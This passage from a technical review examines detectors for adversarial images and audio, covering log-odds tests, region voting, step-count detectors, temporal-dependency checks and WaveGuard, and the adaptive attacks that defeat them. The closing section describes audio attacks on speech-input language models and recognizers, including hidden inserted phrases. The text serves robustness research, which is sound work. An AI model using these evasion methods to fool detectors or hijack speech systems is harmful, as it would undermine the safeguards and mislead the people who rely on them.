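After retraining, the detector caught more examples of the old attack but almost none of a new one. At a false positive rate of 1%, the final detector caught 49.4% of the ordinary mimicry examples and 0.6% of the adapted ones.

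Hosseini and colleagues conclude that statistics of the logits cannot be used to detect adversarial examples, but their experiment covers only one network, one dataset and one small detector, and this part uses a single noise level. A larger detector or more rounds might do better. Results for the log-odds test also vary between datasets. Against attackers without access to the network's parameters, *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) measured an average improvement of 19.3 percentage points on CIFAR-10 but only 2.3 on Fashion-MNIST. Neither Tramèr's group nor Hosseini's attacked the ImageNet versions. Roth and colleagues' budget there, 2/255, is much tighter than the limit Sabour and colleagues used.

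There is still good reason to expect the same outcome on other ordinary networks, because the detector uses only 20 numbers and the attacker can adjust 3,072 pixel values to control them. If the attacker can give those numbers any values that are common among clean images, no rule based on them can separate adversarial images from clean ones, however long the detector is trained. Retraining helps only if the attacker cannot reach some of those values within the perturbation budget, and that depends on the classifier.

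### Pairing the test with an adversarially trained classifier

Adversarial training might keep an attack from reaching those values. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) took pairs of unrelated photographs and tried to change the first so that the network's last hidden layer responded to it as it did to the second. Small changes made the responses similar in an ordinary ResNet-50, but an adversarially trained one gave similar responses only when the allowed change was much larger than the perturbations used in training, and by then the first photograph had begun to look like the second.

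Tramèr and colleagues infer that logit matching would probably fail if the log-odds test used an adversarially trained classifier. They leave it to the reader to determine how well the test would work on such a classifier and whether a different attack would defeat the combination.

The inference is reasonable but not certain, because Engstrom and colleagues tried to match a whole hidden layer, which is much harder than matching the ten logits computed from it. An attacker does not even have to match the logits, as long as the label is wrong and s₁ + s₂ is small.

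Adding the test should at least do little harm. It does not alter the classifier, so if no perturbation within the budget could get an image misclassified before, none can afterward, and the only drawback is false positives. Defenses that change the network itself can make it less robust. For example, the network with jumping logits had a reported accuracy of 50.0% under attack when its designers combined it with adversarial training, but Tramèr and colleagues reduced this to 0.16%.

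In Roth and colleagues' comparison, the adversarially trained wide ResNet classified 87.3% of clean images correctly, but only 55.2% under PGD. To benefit this model, the test would have to catch the attacks that cause this drop of about 32 percentage points.

Combining the two defenses might work because the attacker has to defeat both within the same perturbation limit. Changing the label on an adversarially trained network uses up much of that limit, and may leave too little to make the image resist noise as well. *Attack as Defense* (2021) reports similar results for another detector, which attacks each incoming image and flags those whose label changes too easily. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with an L2 limit of 1.6, the C&W attack with κ = 0 succeeded on 72% of images without the detector and on none with it. Raising κ makes an adversarial example's label harder to change,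 but requires a larger perturbation. At κ = 10 the attack stayed within the limit on only 21% of images even without the detector, and with the detector its success rate never exceeded 3%.

This evidence is encouraging but weak, because the attacker only increased κ. *Attack as Defense* dismisses a direct attack on the detector as infeasible because the number of steps needed to change a label has no gradient. But attackers have got around missing gradients before, for example with BPDA. The idea of combining the two defenses remains current. In *A Few Large Shifts*, Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025) present compatibility with adversarially trained classifiers as an advantage of detectors in general.

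However, the log-odds test measures drift, which comes from curvature, and Paiton and colleagues found that adversarial training makes the decision boundary much flatter. On an adversarially trained network, noise may therefore barely change the log-odds of clean or adversarial images, leaving the test little to detect. *Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks* (2021) also finds that these networks have smaller gaps between their logits on average. Normal values of s₂ are therefore smaller, so an adversarial example needs a smaller lead to look normal.

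An attack designed for this combination would probably include s₂ directly in its objective, as Tramèr and colleagues suggest, instead of copying logits. It could then increase the wrong class's lead only until the label holds under noise, and use the rest of its budget to reduce whatever the test still detects.

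## Two opposed tests at once: stability under noise and closeness to the boundary

The attacks on dropout and on the log-odds test both produced adversarial examples that withstand noise, so a noise test alone may not catch them. Such examples usually lie well inside the region of the wrong class, while clean images tend to lie close to a decision boundary. *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images* (Yu, Hu and colleagues, 2019) presents a detector based on this difference. It combines a noise test with one that flags an image if it is too hard to push into another class.

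### Voting over random points

*Mitigating Evasion Attacks to Deep Neural Networks via Region-based Classification* (Cao and Gong, 2017) proposes replacing the classifier's prediction with a vote. The method draws random points from a small cube centred on the image, in which each pixel value differs from the original by at most r, then classifies every point and returns the most common label. This corrects the labels of adversarial images instead of flagging them. Cao and Gong preferred correction because a person would have to label flagged images, which is hard to arrange for a self-driving car.

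They got the idea from an experiment on an image of a handwritten 0. They used the C&W attack to make nine adversarial versions of it, one targeting each of the other digits, and then classified 10,000 random points around each version. Around most of them, the majority of points were still labelled 0.

A larger cube extends further back across the boundary, but eventually it also lowers accuracy on clean images. Cao and Gong therefore increased r in steps of 0.01 as long as accuracy on clean images stayed at least as high as the ordinary classifier's. This gave r = 0.3 on MNIST and 0.02, about 5/255, on CIFAR-10. With 1,000 points per image, accuracy on clean test images was unchanged, at 99.4% and 90.1%.

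The vote cut the success rate of targeted C&W L2 attacks with κ = 0 from 100% to 0.2% on MNIST and 2.6% on CIFAR-10. It did much worse against cruder attacks that overshoot the boundary. When any wrong label counted as a success, FGSM still succeeded on 80% of MNIST digits and every CIFAR-10 image.

Cao and Gong also found that C&W could beat the vote if they raised κ. They tried values of κ up to 40 and kept the smallest successful perturbation for each image. With this method, the attack succeeded every time on both datasets. The average L2 distortion on CIFAR-10 was 0.26, compared with 0.18 for the undefended network. They objected that many of the high-confidence MNIST digits no longer looked like the original digit. That objection is weak for CIFAR-10, where a distortion of 0.26 spread evenly over the image changes each value by about 1 step out of 255.

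Their other adapted attack took a finished C&W perturbation and lengthened it without changing its direction. Its success rate peaked at 64% on MNIST digits, with the perturbation doubled, and at 85% on CIFAR-10 images, with the perturbation 2.8 times as long. Longer perturbations succeeded less often because the images passed through the target class's region and into another.

### Building in a margin

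He, Li and Song (2018), in *Decision Boundary Analysis of Adversarial Examples*, designed an attack specifically for the vote. Their attack, OptMargin, does not require high confidence. It requires the classifier to be wrong at several points around the image. The attacker chooses 19 random vectors v₁, …, v₁₉ of equal length, all perpendicular to one another, adds v₂₀ = 0 and minimises

‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · Σᵢ ℓ(x′ + vᵢ)

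where ℓ is the C&W loss with κ = 0. This is the method that Carlini and Wagner used against dropout, with fixed shifts of the image in place of frozen sub-networks. The classifier only has to be barely wrong at each of the 20 points, but the image in the middle then has a margin of safety in many directions.

He, Li and Song tested OptMargin on a region-based classifier that took 100 votes per image. The classifier correctly labelled 95% of ordinary C&W examples on MNIST and 71% on CIFAR-10, but only 1% and 5% of OptMargin examples. On CIFAR-10, OptMargin's typical (root-mean-square) change to a pixel value was 1.13 steps out of 255, compared with 0.82 for C&W with κ = 0 and 2.86 with κ = 40. On MNIST, the distortion roughly doubled and became visible, though the original digit was still clear. In a smaller test on ImageNet, the vote's accuracy fell from 66% on clean images to 16% on attacked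 ones.

They then searched beyond the cube, moving outwards from each CIFAR-10 image in 1,000 random directions and recording the distance to the first boundary and the class behind it. OptMargin examples were still less resistant to random noise than clean images. A small neural network trained on these measurements separated the two kinds of image with 90.4% accuracy on MNIST.

That figure depends on training the network on OptMargin examples. When trained only on ordinary C&W examples, the network missed 74.1% of the OptMargin ones on the same classifier. Nobody had yet attacked the new detector directly, and He, Li and Song did not settle whether an attacker could imitate the boundaries around clean images.

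### A lower and an upper limit on the distance

Yu and colleagues measure the distance to the boundary in the direction an attacker would take, not in random directions. Their detector makes three measurements, where p(x) is the vector of softmax probabilities:

- Δ = ‖p(x) − p(x + η)‖₁, the change in the probabilities when Gaussian noise η is added.
- Kₜ, the number of gradient steps needed to move the image into a chosen other class.
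- Kᵤ, the number of gradient steps needed to move it into any other class.

The detector flags the image if any of the three exceeds its threshold. To obtain Kₜ and Kᵤ, it runs an attack on every image it receives, including those already attacked. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 on ImageNet and 0.01 on CIFAR-10, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

The two tests conflict because, in a linear model with two classes, both depend on the image's distance r from the boundary. An image passes a noise test that allows a 2% chance of a changed label only if r is at least about twice the noise's standard deviation. It passes a step test with a limit of K gradient steps, each of length s, only if r is at most Ks. A high-confidence adversarial example has a large r, which helps it pass the noise test but makes it fail the step test. A C&W example with κ = 0 has a small r, which helps it pass the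 step test but makes it fail the noise test.

Under the same model, an attacker could pass both tests by moving the image across the boundary and stopping at a distance that satisfies both limits. Such distances must exist because clean images have to pass too. Ending up as far beyond the boundary as the image started in front of it takes twice the perturbation needed to reach the boundary. On ImageNet, the detector's search for Kₜ changes most clean images' labels within a limit of 0.03 per pixel value, and Yu and colleagues allow the attacker 0.1, which is more than twice that. If networks were linear, the detector would therefore fail at that budget.

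The detector therefore works only if, in real networks, the regions of wrong labels around a photograph contain hardly any points that are both stable under noise and a few gradient steps from another class.

Yu and colleagues found some support for this on 1,000 ImageNet images. When they attacked only the classifier, Δ stayed high enough to separate the adversarial examples perfectly from clean images. When the attack also minimised Δ, the two groups began to overlap after about 100 steps. But Kₜ began to rise at almost the same point, and after 400 steps the middle part of its range for adversarial examples barely overlapped with that for clean images.

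### The four-term attack

In the static tests on ImageNet, with a budget of 0.03, the detector caught 97.6% of PGD examples and 98.1% of examples made with the C&W loss, at a false positive rate of 5%. Feature squeezing caught 66.9% and 30.4%. With a budget of 0.1, the new detector's rates fell to 89.6% and 57.0%. That budget, about 25/255, is three times the usual limit on CIFAR-10 and often distorts an image noticeably.

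For the adaptive tests, Yu and colleagues wrote a loss with one term for the classifier and one for each measurement:

L = λL₁ + L₂ + L₃ + L₄

- L₁ pushes the image into the target class t. It aims for the clean image's own probabilities with those of the true class and t swapped. Like logit matching, this avoids excessive confidence.
- L₂ is the average of Δ over random noise.
- L₃ takes one gradient step from x′ towards a random other class. It is small if the classifier then favours that class.
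- L₄ takes one gradient step away from t. It is small if the classifier then no longer favours t.

L₃ and L₄ stand in for Kₜ and Kᵤ, which are whole numbers and have no gradient. L₃ and L₄ contain gradient steps, so Yu and colleagues used BPDA to approximate their gradients. They set λ to 2 on ImageNet and 3 on CIFAR-10 so that nearly every attack would fool the classifier.

The table gives detection rates on ImageNet for the version of this attack based on the PGD loss, with a budget of 0.1. Each column uses thresholds that give a false positive rate of 20%:

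| Attacker's learning rate | Δ alone | Kₜ alone | Kᵤ alone | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 58.5% | 20.5% | 0.1% | 49.4% |
| 0.03 | 13.2% | 64.9% | 0.1% | 49.0% |
| 0.1 | 6.6% | 72.4% | 0.2% | 61.2% |

The combined detector sometimes catches fewer adversarial examples than its best single test would alone, because each test needs a looser threshold to keep the overall false positive rate at 20%.

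The combined detector's lowest detection rate, 49.0%, was also the lowest across the versions of the attack based on the C&W loss. On CIFAR-10 the lowest was 37.4%. At a false positive rate of 10%, these two rates fell to 26.4% and 18.7%. The results are modest, since flagging images at random would catch 20% at the higher false positive rate and 10% at the lower, but a similar attack had reduced feature squeezing's detection rate to 0% on ImageNet.

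Yu and colleagues said that their attack could be the best possible one based on gradients alone, and they called the two kinds of test mutually exclusive, but they did not describe the detector as impervious. They also reported that on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 0.03, the detector caught 84.0% of examples from the strongest PGD attack, while an adversarially trained network classified 45.8% correctly.

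In the table, a low learning rate produced examples that mostly failed the noise test, and a high one produced examples that mostly failed the step test. These results could also mean that a rate in between might produce images that pass both.

### Four terms that are hard to minimise together

Tramèr and colleagues doubted that any optimiser could reduce all four terms at once. Only L₁ has its own weight, so they suspected that the other three would barely affect the result. Balancing even two terms often takes careful tuning, as Carlini and Wagner found with dropout.

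Yu and colleagues plotted the loss terms during the attack. L₁ fell steadily, L₂ rose and then returned to its starting level, and L₃ stayed high. They took this as evidence of an inherent conflict between the tests, but a badly balanced loss could produce the same curves.

The loss is also stricter than the detector. L₃ rewards images that a single step would push into another class, although the detector accepts any number of steps up to its threshold. L₂ keeps rewarding a smaller Δ after the image has passed the noise test. The attack can therefore use its perturbation budget to improve a measurement that already passes while another is still over its limit.

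Tramèr and colleagues also criticise the use of BPDA, which they say suits only functions that are already almost differentiable. Using BPDA was probably not the main problem, because the ImageNet attack was no stronger when Yu and colleagues repeated it with exact gradients through the inner steps. The lowest detection rate was 53.6% at a false positive rate of 20%, and the attack took about twice as long.

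### Gradient steps without the sign

The static results were another warning sign. With a budget of 0.1 and a false positive rate of 10%, PGD examples got past the detector 8.5% of the time, while examples made with the C&W loss did so 32.2% of the time. Tramèr and colleagues normally see these two losses differ by a few percentage points at most. The gap alone proved little, because detectors can react differently to different attacks, but it led the researchers to inspect the code.

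They found that the PGD implementation did not take the sign of the gradient, so a small gradient gave a small step. The defense's designers told them this was intentional.

The size of the gradient depends heavily on the classifier's confidence. Suppose there are two classes and the classifier gives the predicted one a probability of p. With g as the log-odds, the gradient of the usual loss has these sizes:

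moving away from the predicted class: (1 − p) · ‖∇g‖

moving towards the other class: p · ‖∇g‖

When p = 0.9999, the first is about 10,000 times smaller than the second, although both lead to the same boundary. Tramèr and colleagues report that the gradient's size is often 10⁻⁵ or lower when the classifier is confident and can reach 1 when the top two classes are nearly tied. The gradient of the C&W loss varies much less, which explains why the two losses gave such different results.

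The effect on the adaptive attack is uncertain. Yu and colleagues write that all their attacks used the Adam optimiser, which adjusts its steps to the size of recent gradients. This would have compensated for some of the variation.

The detector had the same problem, because its step counts also came from PGD without the sign. For a confident prediction, Kᵤ mostly measures how small the gradient is, rather than the distance to the boundary as intended. Because of this, the search for Kᵤ on ImageNet needs a step size of 0.2 and up to 1,000 steps, while the search for Kₜ uses a step size of 0.005 and at most 200. On CIFAR-10, clean images took so many steps that Kᵤ caught none of the targeted adversarial examples. Computing Kᵤ was also the slowest part of the detector, taking about 5 seconds for a clean image.

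Tramèr and colleagues think the detector would probably have worked better with the sign. They did not test that version.

### Searching along a line

Their own attack does not use the four-term loss. It starts by running 100 steps of standard PGD, with the sign, to produce an adversarial example x′ with high confidence. This passes the noise test but is too far from the boundary. The attack then looks for a suitable point on the straight line between x′ and the original image x:

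x_α = α · x′ + (1 − α) · x

At α = 0 this is the original image, and at α = 1 it is the high-confidence example. Every point on the line is within the budget because its perturbation is only α times as large as that of x′.

Tramèr and colleagues first tried 1,000 values of α for each image. This took several minutes per image, because the detector runs PGD on every point, and it missed some solutions that a finer search would have found. They then switched to a binary search, which starts with the limits α_low = 0 and α_high = 1, tests the midpoint and moves one limit there.

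The definition of x_α determines which limit to move:

- If the point passes the noise test but takes too many steps to push into another class, it is too far past the boundary. The search has to move back towards the original, so α_high becomes the midpoint.
- If the point fails the noise test but passes the step test, it is too close to the boundary. The search has to move towards x′, so α_low becomes the midpoint.
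- If it fails both tests, the attack makes a new x′ and starts again.

The published description reverses the first two updates. This is probably an error, because following it would move the search away from the solution. The attack must also check the label, because points close to the original can pass both tests and still be classified correctly. When that happens, the attack sets α_low to the midpoint.

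Here is the search with invented numbers, for a detector that accepts a Δ of up to 0.30 and up to 20 steps:

| α | Label | Δ | Steps | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Wrong | 0.05 | 52 | Too far, so α_high = 0.5 |
| 0.25 | Correct | not needed | not needed | Not yet across, so α_low = 0.25 |
| 0.375 | Wrong | 0.70 | 4 | Too close, so α_low = 0.375 |
| 0.4375 | Wrong | 0.15 | 28 | Too far, so α_high = 0.4375 |
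| 0.40625 | Wrong | 0.27 | 16 | Passes both tests |

The search succeeds if Δ falls below its limit before the number of steps exceeds its limit. If the tests were mutually exclusive, the number of steps would always exceed its limit first, and no point on the line would pass both.

Tramèr and colleagues reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet, and the detector flagged none of the adversarial examples. The ImageNet result matters more because Yu and colleagues had already advised against using the detector on data like CIFAR-10. Their network tolerated only a tenth as much noise there, and they expected clean images to lie further from the boundary.

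The attack used the original threat model, and Tramèr and colleagues give no separate figures for the smaller budget of 0.03. A smaller budget might leave some images without a point that passes both tests. In the linear model, for example, an image that needs a change of 0.02 to reach the boundary needs 0.04 to end up equally far past it, which is over the 0.03 budget.

### Why the simpler attack worked

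The line search adjusts only one number. It uses the detector's decision as a yes-or-no check, so it needs no gradient through the step counts and no weights to balance the tests. It also stops as soon as both measurements are within their limits, whereas the four-term loss continues to penalize them.

For Tramèr and colleagues, the more important advantage of a simple attack is that it is easier to repair. When their first search failed on some images, they tried more values of α and found that the original values had been spaced too far apart. A four-term attack could fail because of any of its terms, their weights, the approximated gradients or the strength of the defense. Tramèr and colleagues also suggest that logit matching might defeat this detector, but they did not try it.

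Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, developed a way to check whether an attack is too weak before anyone finds a better one. For each test image, they replace the defended network's last layer with a two-class layer, which they train to separate random points well within the perturbation budget from random points at its edge. The points at the edge are then known adversarial examples. If the attack cannot find any, its failure against the real defense is not good evidence of robustness.

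For a detector, they choose edge points that it accepts, so the attack has to find an unflagged example. An attack that ignores the detector might still pass this test if the detector rarely flags anything in the modified problem. They therefore add an inverted test, in which the attack has to find an example that the detector flags.

Zimmermann and colleagues examined thirteen published defenses, and the original evaluations of eleven failed the check. They broke two of those eleven with stronger attacks, and other researchers had already broken the other nine. An attack needs to pass the check, but passing does not prove that it is strong enough, since the real defense may be harder to attack than the modified one.

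## Speech recognition: rounding, resampling and cutting audio

For a speech recognizer, an adversarial example is a recording that people hear as one sentence and the system transcribes as another. A digital recording of speech is a list of numbers, usually 16,000 per second, each between −32,768 and 32,767. The attacker adds a small positive or negative number to each one. In 2018 Carlini and Wagner used this method to make DeepSpeech, Mozilla's open recognizer, output phrases of their choice.

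DeepSpeech divides a recording into short frames and gives every character a probability in each frame. Many frame-by-frame sequences spell the same phrase, because one sound can last several frames. Carlini and Wagner's attack therefore uses the CTC loss, which adds up the probabilities of all the sequences that spell the target phrase and is low when that total is high. Tramèr and colleagues point out that attacks without a target phrase typically just cause misspellings, so most tests of detectors use one.

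Researchers usually measure the loudness of a perturbation δ relative to the recording x, in decibels:

dBₓ(δ) = 20 · log₁₀( max|δ| / max|x| )

At −20 dB, the perturbation's peak is a tenth of the speech's peak. The background noise in a quiet room is about 31 dB quieter than a person talking.

### Comparing two transcripts

A detector for speech has to compare texts instead of labels. The standard measure counts the substitutions S, deletions D and insertions I needed to turn one text into the other, then divides by the length N of the reference text:

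error rate = (S + D + I) / N

The word error rate is the number of word errors divided by the number of words in the reference, and the character error rate is the same ratio for characters. If the reference is "then good bye said the rats" and the recognizer outputs "then good bye said the raps", one word in six and one character in 27 are wrong, so the word error rate is 17% and the character error rate is 4%. Either rate can exceed 100% because insertions count as errors.

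### Rounding, smoothing and resampling

Yang, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency*, first tested whether simple transformations could restore the original sentence. They rounded each value to a multiple of 256, replaced it with the median of its neighbors, or reduced the sampling rate from 16 to 8 kHz and then restored it. These are the word error rates on DeepSpeech, measured against what the speaker really said, for two collections of recorded speech:

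| Transformation | LibriSpeech, clean | LibriSpeech, adversarial | Common Voice, clean | Common Voice, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1% | 102.8% | 27.5% | 95.9% |
| Rounding | 3.5% | 29.1% | 42.9% | 70.7% |
| Median smoothing | 3.6% | 35.1% | 27.0% | 73.6% |
| Resampling | 11.8% | 41.2% | 31.2% | 69.6% |

The transformations recovered much of the original text on LibriSpeech, which consists of audiobook readings, but little on Common Voice, which consists of volunteers' recordings. They worked better on a classifier that recognizes single spoken commands, where rounding cut an attack's success rate from 84% to 2.1%, although only 63.8% of the adversarial examples regained their original label.

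Yang and colleagues then adapted the attack to each transformation. Resampling, averaging and median smoothing all have usable gradients. For rounding, they restricted the perturbation to multiples of the rounding step q. Adding a multiple of q before rounding has the same effect as adding it afterward, so rounding leaves the perturbation unchanged. The adapted attacks succeeded on 90% to 100% of recordings.

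On Common Voice, the attack on rounding raised the average perturbation from −35.7 dB to −9.5 dB, about a twentyfold increase in amplitude. This is louder than the −15 to −45 dB range that Yang and colleagues describe as tolerable to listeners. Much of the increase probably came from restricting the attack to whole rounding steps. A value near a rounding boundary needs only a small change to round to the next step, but this attack could not make changes that small.

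### Checking the first part of a recording

Their detector relies on the order of speech in time. It transcribes the first part of the recording and compares the result with the same length of text from the start of the full transcript. The first half of a clean recording should produce roughly the first half of its transcript. An adversarial perturbation computed for the whole recording may not work on the shorter piece.

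In one example, the speech recognizer transcribes the full adversarial recording as "this is an adversarial example", but transcribes its first half alone as "thes on adequate". None of those words match the corresponding part of the full transcript, "this is an adver". For the clean recording about the rats, the transcript of the first half differs from the corresponding part of the full transcript by one letter.

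The detector reached an AUC of 0.936 on Common Voice and 0.930 on LibriSpeech when it cut the audio at the halfway point and used the word error rate as the score. It also detected every example from CommanderSong, an attack that hides spoken commands in music. Yang and colleagues did not test it on the one-second commands, which are too short to show much dependence over time.

The first of three adaptive attacks perturbed only the part before the cut and succeeded on 2% of recordings. The second perturbed the two parts separately and joined them, which failed because the recognizer uses context from both sides of the join. In one case it transcribed the separate parts as "this is an" and "adversarial example", but the joined recording as "this is a quantity of people and set to work in a lift".

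The third attack added the loss for the whole recording to the loss for its first part. It could also include several cutting points at once. These are the detector's AUC scores, where 0.5 is chance:

| Cutting points in the attack | Detector cuts at 1/2 | Detector cuts at random between 0.2 and 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.607 | 0.889 |
| 1/2, 2/3 | 0.633 | 0.801 |
| 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 | 0.665 | 0.785 |
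| 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, 4/5 | 0.701 | 0.742 |
| 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, 4/5, 5/6 | 0.736 | 0.734 |

Yang and colleagues' results give reason to doubt their conclusion that a random cut makes the detector robust. A fixed cut was close to useless against an attacker who knew it, and the random cut got steadily weaker as the attack covered more cut points. An attack that drew its own cuts at random, much like EOT, did worse than most of these attacks, leaving the detector with an AUC of 0.873. This attack matched the defense most closely, so its poor result is odd and suggests a problem with the optimization.

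### The attack that fooled every cut

Tramèr and colleagues noticed a more basic warning sign in that the adaptive attacks often failed even though they had no limit on distortion. An attacker with no limit should always succeed, if only by drowning out the original recording.

They thought the third attack was almost the right one, and suspected either its single weight for both losses or a fault in the implementation. They could not check, because the code for the attack was not public. They wrote their own version, which minimizes

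L(f(x′), t) + L(f(x′ₚᵣₑ), tₚᵣₑ)

where f is the recognizer, t the target phrase and x′ₚᵣₑ the first part of the recording. The text tₚᵣₑ is the start of the target phrase, cut to the length of whatever the recognizer currently outputs for x′ₚᵣₑ. If the first half currently gives 14 characters and the target is "this is an adversarial example", the attack pushes that half towards "this is an adv".

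The loss for the first part should be based on the target phrase, which is fixed from the start. The current full transcript is still wrong in the early steps, so pushing the first part towards it would make the two losses conflict.

To handle the random cut, they required the attack to work with cuts at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 of the recording at once, and found that it then also worked at the points in between. Three cuts were probably enough because neighboring cuts share most of their audio. Whenever an example fooled both the recognizer and the detector, the attack lowered the distortion limit and continued.

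Every recording produced the target phrase and evaded the detector. The largest change to any value in a recording had a median of 46, compared with 41 for the undefended recognizer, so evading the detector made the perturbation about 1 dB louder. The single weight was good enough, so the original attack must have failed for some other reason.

### WaveGuard

*WaveGuard* (Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues, 2021) applies the idea behind feature squeezing to speech. It transcribes a recording before and after a transformation and flags the recording if the character error rate between the two transcripts exceeds a threshold. This rate uses the length of the longer transcript as its denominator, so it cannot exceed 100%. For DeepSpeech, the thresholds ranged from 0.32 to 0.48, depending on the transformation.

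Three of their five transformations are simple: rounding to 6 bits, resampling through 6 kHz, and a filter that weakens very low and high frequencies. The other two re-synthesize the speech from a compact description:

- Mel inversion measures the energy in 80 frequency bands over time, spaced to suit human hearing. It discards the phase, which records how the waves line up, then estimates a new waveform from the energies.
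- Linear predictive coding (LPC) models the vocal tract as a filter. It describes each 25-millisecond window by 20 filter coefficients and rebuilds the sound by passing random noise through the filter.

On 100 Common Voice recordings, every transformation detected at least 95% of examples from three static targeted attacks, one of which was designed to survive playback in a room. Detection accuracy was lower, 83% to 92%, for a universal perturbation, a single sound that garbles any recording without aiming for a particular phrase.

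One attack made DeepSpeech transcribe "i'm sure i don't know what you're talking about" as "browse to evil dot com". After Mel inversion, DeepSpeech produced the original sentence with one letter missing.

### The adaptive test

The adaptive attack minimizes the sum of the CTC losses for the target phrase on the original and transformed recordings. Hussain and colleagues first used BPDA with the identity function as the stand-in. This defeated rounding and filtering, but it caused heavy distortion with resampling and failed against re-synthesis. They therefore wrote differentiable versions of resampling and both re-synthesis methods for the backward pass.

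These are the results on DeepSpeech. The bound is the largest change the attack could make to any value at the start, and the next column gives the average it ended with:

| Transformation | Bound | Largest change | Loudness | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 81 | −45.3 dB | |
| Filtering | 500 | 92 | −44.1 dB | 0.45 |
| Rounding | 500 | 215 | −36.7 dB | 0.11 |
| Resampling | 500 | 342 | −32.7 dB | 0.31 |
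| Mel inversion | 500 | 500 | −29.4 dB | 0.97 |
| LPC | 500 | 500 | −29.4 dB | 0.94 |
| Mel inversion | 1,000 | 1,000 | −23.5 dB | 0.92 |
| LPC | 1,000 | 1,000 | −23.5 dB | 0.77 |
| Mel inversion | 4,000 | 2,461 | −15.1 dB | 0.48 |
| LPC | 4,000 | 2,167 | −16.7 dB | 0.21 |

An AUC below 0.5 means that the adversarial recordings tended to look more normal than the clean ones, as adversarial images did in He and colleagues' attack on feature squeezing for CIFAR-10.

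The three simple transformations failed against quiet perturbations. Rounding to 6 bits spaces the levels about 1,000 apart, four times as far as in Yang and colleagues' test, yet this attack got past it with perturbations roughly 20 times smaller relative to the speech. This supports the view that the earlier attack was loud because it could only change the audio in whole rounding steps.

Re-synthesis held up much better. Hussain and colleagues count it as broken only when the AUC falls to 0.5, which takes 27 to 30 times the distortion needed to fool the undefended recognizer. They call such perturbations clearly audible, though they would fall just within the range of loudness that Yang and colleagues treat as tolerable.

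LPC also starts to fail well before that point. With a bound of 1,000, its accuracy was 72.5% on a test set that was half adversarial. If it accepted nearly all the clean recordings, it caught only about 45% of the adversarial ones. The attack ran until both transcripts matched the target phrase exactly, which is stricter than the LPC detector requires, since it accepts two transcripts that differ by up to 38%.

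### Lost detail or missing gradients

Hussain and colleagues conclude that findings about images do not fully apply to speech. An image attack has to produce one label before and after the transformation, while a speech attack has to produce the right characters throughout the recording, and each character depends on the surrounding sound. But the attack on temporal dependency also had to do this, for up to four transcripts, and it needed only 12% more distortion.

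Re-synthesis resisted attack partly because its gradient was missing. When the attack on LPC used the identity function as a stand-in to compute gradients, the detector caught 100% of its examples, even when the bound on the perturbation rose to 16,000. A perturbation that large can be louder than the speech. In most recordings, the attacker could use it to cancel the original voice and substitute someone reading the target phrase, which the detector should accept like any other clean recording. The attack's failure at that bound must therefore come from the optimizer. With a better gradient, the attack broke LPC at a bound of about 2,200.

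*Towards Understanding and Mitigating Audio Adversarial Examples for Speaker Recognition* (2022) reports a similar pattern for systems that identify who is speaking. BPDA with the identity function defeated rounding and variable-bit-rate compression but not constant-bit-rate compression. The identity function approximates rounding well because rounding keeps each value close to the original, but re-synthesis can produce a recording that sounds similar and has very different sample values.

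Re-synthesis also discards more information. At 16,000 values per second, each LPC window covers 200 new values and replaces them with 20 coefficients. A perturbation survives only if it changes those coefficients, which describe the features that distinguish one vowel or consonant from another. This makes it harder for the attacker to change the transcript without changing what people hear. The closest equivalent for images is rounding MNIST digits to 1 bit.

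The measured distortions don't distinguish between the two effects. Even with the better gradients, the attack gave both losses equal weight, and each figure is only an upper limit on the distortion needed. Against Mel inversion, with a distortion bound of 500, the attack produced the target phrase on the untransformed recording in only 34% of cases, although a distortion of 81 was enough when it didn't have to evade the detector. Producing the phrase and evading the detector may conflict within that bound, or the attack may have balanced the two goals badly.

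Making finished perturbations louder did not help a static attacker. Hussain and colleagues scaled them up to a largest change of 8,000, and re-synthesis still detected about 99% of them. This is a weaker test than Sharma and Chen's attack on feature squeezing, which searched for new perturbations with a larger margin.

### Later detectors and current recognizers

*Noise Flooding for Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples Against Automatic Speech Recognition* (Rajaratnam, 2018) added random noise to particular frequency bands and scored each input by how much noise it took to change the prediction. On a classifier of spoken commands, the combined detector found 93.5% of adversarial examples, and 91.8% of the inputs it flagged were adversarial.

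*DistriBlock* (Pizarro, Kolossa and Fischer, 2023) tested noise flooding and temporal dependency on seven newer recognizers in four languages. Against static C&W attacks, the average AUC was 0.90 for noise flooding and 0.95 for temporal dependency. Against PGD without a target phrase, the averages fell to 0.80 and 0.74, respectively.

Pizarro and colleagues' detector looks for unusual uncertainty in the recognizer's output probabilities and reached 0.99 on the C&W attacks. An adaptive attack reduced its accuracy to around chance but made the perturbations much louder. On average, they were at most 18 dB below the speech, compared with at least 31 dB before. Pizarro and colleagues then caught most of these noisy examples by comparing transcripts before and after filtering, but they did not test this second check against an attack that took the filter into account. In the WaveGuard experiments,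 including a filter in the attack raised the largest change it needed from 81 to 92.

Another approach uses a diffusion model, a generative network that adds noise to a recording and then removes it. In *Detecting and Defending Against Adversarial Attacks on Automatic Speech Recognition*, Kühne, Kitchen and Jensen (2024) report that two steps of added noise were enough to stop targeted attacks on whole sentences.

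Simple transformations still stop attacks on newer systems when the attacker has not prepared for them. *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World* (2025) covers language models that accept speech. Noise reduction at full strength stopped every attack that was played through a loudspeaker and recorded on an iPhone, but the original sound files still worked 70% of the time. An attacker who knew about such defenses could adapt, according to the paper.

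Attacks designed to survive playback already do some of this. In *GhostPrefix*, Liu, Innuganti and Yan (2026) play a sound of about one second before someone speaks. They optimized the sound with EOT over simulated room distortions. Across 13 open recognizers, it inserted a chosen phrase at the start of the transcript in 97.6% of digital tests and 91.5% of tests through the air. Steady background noise barely affected the attack, but short clicks and claps made it noticeably less reliable. A temporal-dependency check would probably miss the inserted phrase, because most cuts would leave the opening sound intact.

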